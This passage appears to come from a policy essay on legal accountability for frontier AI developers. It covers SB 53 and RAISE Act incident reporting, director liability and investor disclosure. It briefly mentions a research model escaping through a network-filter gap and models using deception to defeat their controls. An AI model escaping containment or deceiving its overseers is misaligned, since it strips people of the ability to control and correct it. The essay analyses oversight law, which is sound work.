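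Accountability also depends on which document counts as the legal framework. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties, much as OpenAI did with its Frontier Governance Framework. Breaking a promise in Anthropic's RSP or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is therefore not automatically a breach of SB 53. Lying about the broken promise could be a breach, because the law bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

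Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, and will have 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most kinds of incident count only if they caused harm. If a model escapes and hurts nobody, the company has to report it only if the model used deception to defeat its controls, this happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The escape of OpenAI's research model on 20 September 2026 may not have qualified, since finding a gap in a network filter isn't obviously deception. The first version of the RAISE Act would probably have covered it, because that version also counted critical failures of technical controls that showed an increased risk of critical harm.

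That first version came closest to outlawing bad judgement, because it would have banned deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. It counted internal use as deployment but exempted training, development and evaluation, so even this stricter version would not have restricted the decision to continue developing a model.

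From 1 January 2027, the final RAISE Act will bar large developers from developing a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This requirement works more like a company registration than a licence. The statement must identify the company, its owners and its contacts, although the state can require more information. Davis Polk puts the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day.

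In an early accusation under SB 53, a watchdog called the Midas Project said in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026). They disagreed over whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by any model with High cyber capability, or only by one that could also act alone for long periods. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The watchdog replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the possible violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 sets such a low minimum standard.

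The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but did not announce an investigation. The accusation shows how much an ambiguous framework can protect the company that wrote it. The accusation also concerned a release, for which OpenAI had published a detailed report. An outside group would have had far less information if OpenAI had only continued training the model.

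### When directors can be liable

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Delaware judges rarely second-guess an informed decision that directors made in good faith, even if it turned out badly. The state also lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness. Directors face more legal risk if they make no real effort to oversee a serious danger, or if they knowingly ignore warnings.

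Three people died in 2015 after eating contaminated products from Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let a stockholder sue the company's directors because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety, the most important risk in its business. Boeing's directors faced a similar claim over the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft, which killed 346 people. In 2021 they settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

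By analogy, the directors of an AI company would be most at risk of liability if they never asked how it contained its critical-risk models. If they received regular reports, asked sensible questions and then allowed a disastrous run, they would probably have a good defence. Directors also can't knowingly let the company break the law to make money. SB 53 may therefore matter more to them than its small penalties suggest, because stockholders could bring a separate claim against a board that knowingly allowed a breach.

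In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court confirmed that corporate officers, like directors, have oversight duties and can be liable for ignoring serious warnings in their area of responsibility. A safety officer who buried a report of a failed containment test might face such a claim. But stockholders usually bring these cases on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, not to the people hurt in any resulting accident.

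### What companies tell investors

People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially misleading prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has very few defences, but directors can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and believed the prospectus.

Predictions and opinions are harder cases. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 decision, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. If Anthropic told investors that it believed its safeguards were adequate but omitted that its own experts had found a serious flaw, investors might have a case even if the executives sincerely disagreed with those experts.

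This kind of liability can lead companies to publish safety information. Anthropic may have had other reasons to amend its prospectus when it met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, but a company selling shares has a strong incentive to disclose such a finding.

However, investors can recover only their own losses. If a company hides a reckless restart and nothing goes wrong, its share price may never fall, and investors may have nothing to claim. A cautious pause can lower the share price more than a dangerous decision that stays secret.

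### Whether liability makes people hide evidence

People who fear punishment may avoid writing down doubts or running tests that could incriminate them. Anthropic made a similar argument about declaring thresholds when it dropped its commitment to pause.

Aviation offers some evidence that the worry is justified. In 2001 Denmark introduced confidential reporting for air traffic controllers and protected them from punishment for most honest mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection doesn't explain the whole increase, but controllers had clearly been leaving many incidents unreported.

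This is a good argument against punishing honest mistakes, but not against punishing concealment. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime after hackers stole data on 57 million people. His conviction gives other security chiefs a reason to report breaches promptly.

The size of the penalties matters too. If investigators would find hidden evidence only one time in five, the penalty for hiding a problem must be more than five times the penalty for admitting it, or a selfish manager will do better by hiding it. SB 53's penalties fall far short of this. Suppose a company has broken its framework and would be fined $1 million if it admitted this. If it lies and is found out, it might pay $1 million for the breach and another $1 million for the lie. Considering only the fines, admitting the breach is cheaper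 only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. The damage to the company's reputation would probably deter it more than the fines.

A company can also make evidence harder to avoid or destroy. If it sets the test schedule in advance, nobody has to choose whether to look for bad results. If the monitoring system sends its logs straight to the auditor, the training team can't quietly delete them. Decision-makers could then be protected from punishment for an honest estimate that proved wrong, as long as they recorded it beforehand and disclosed the evidence against it.
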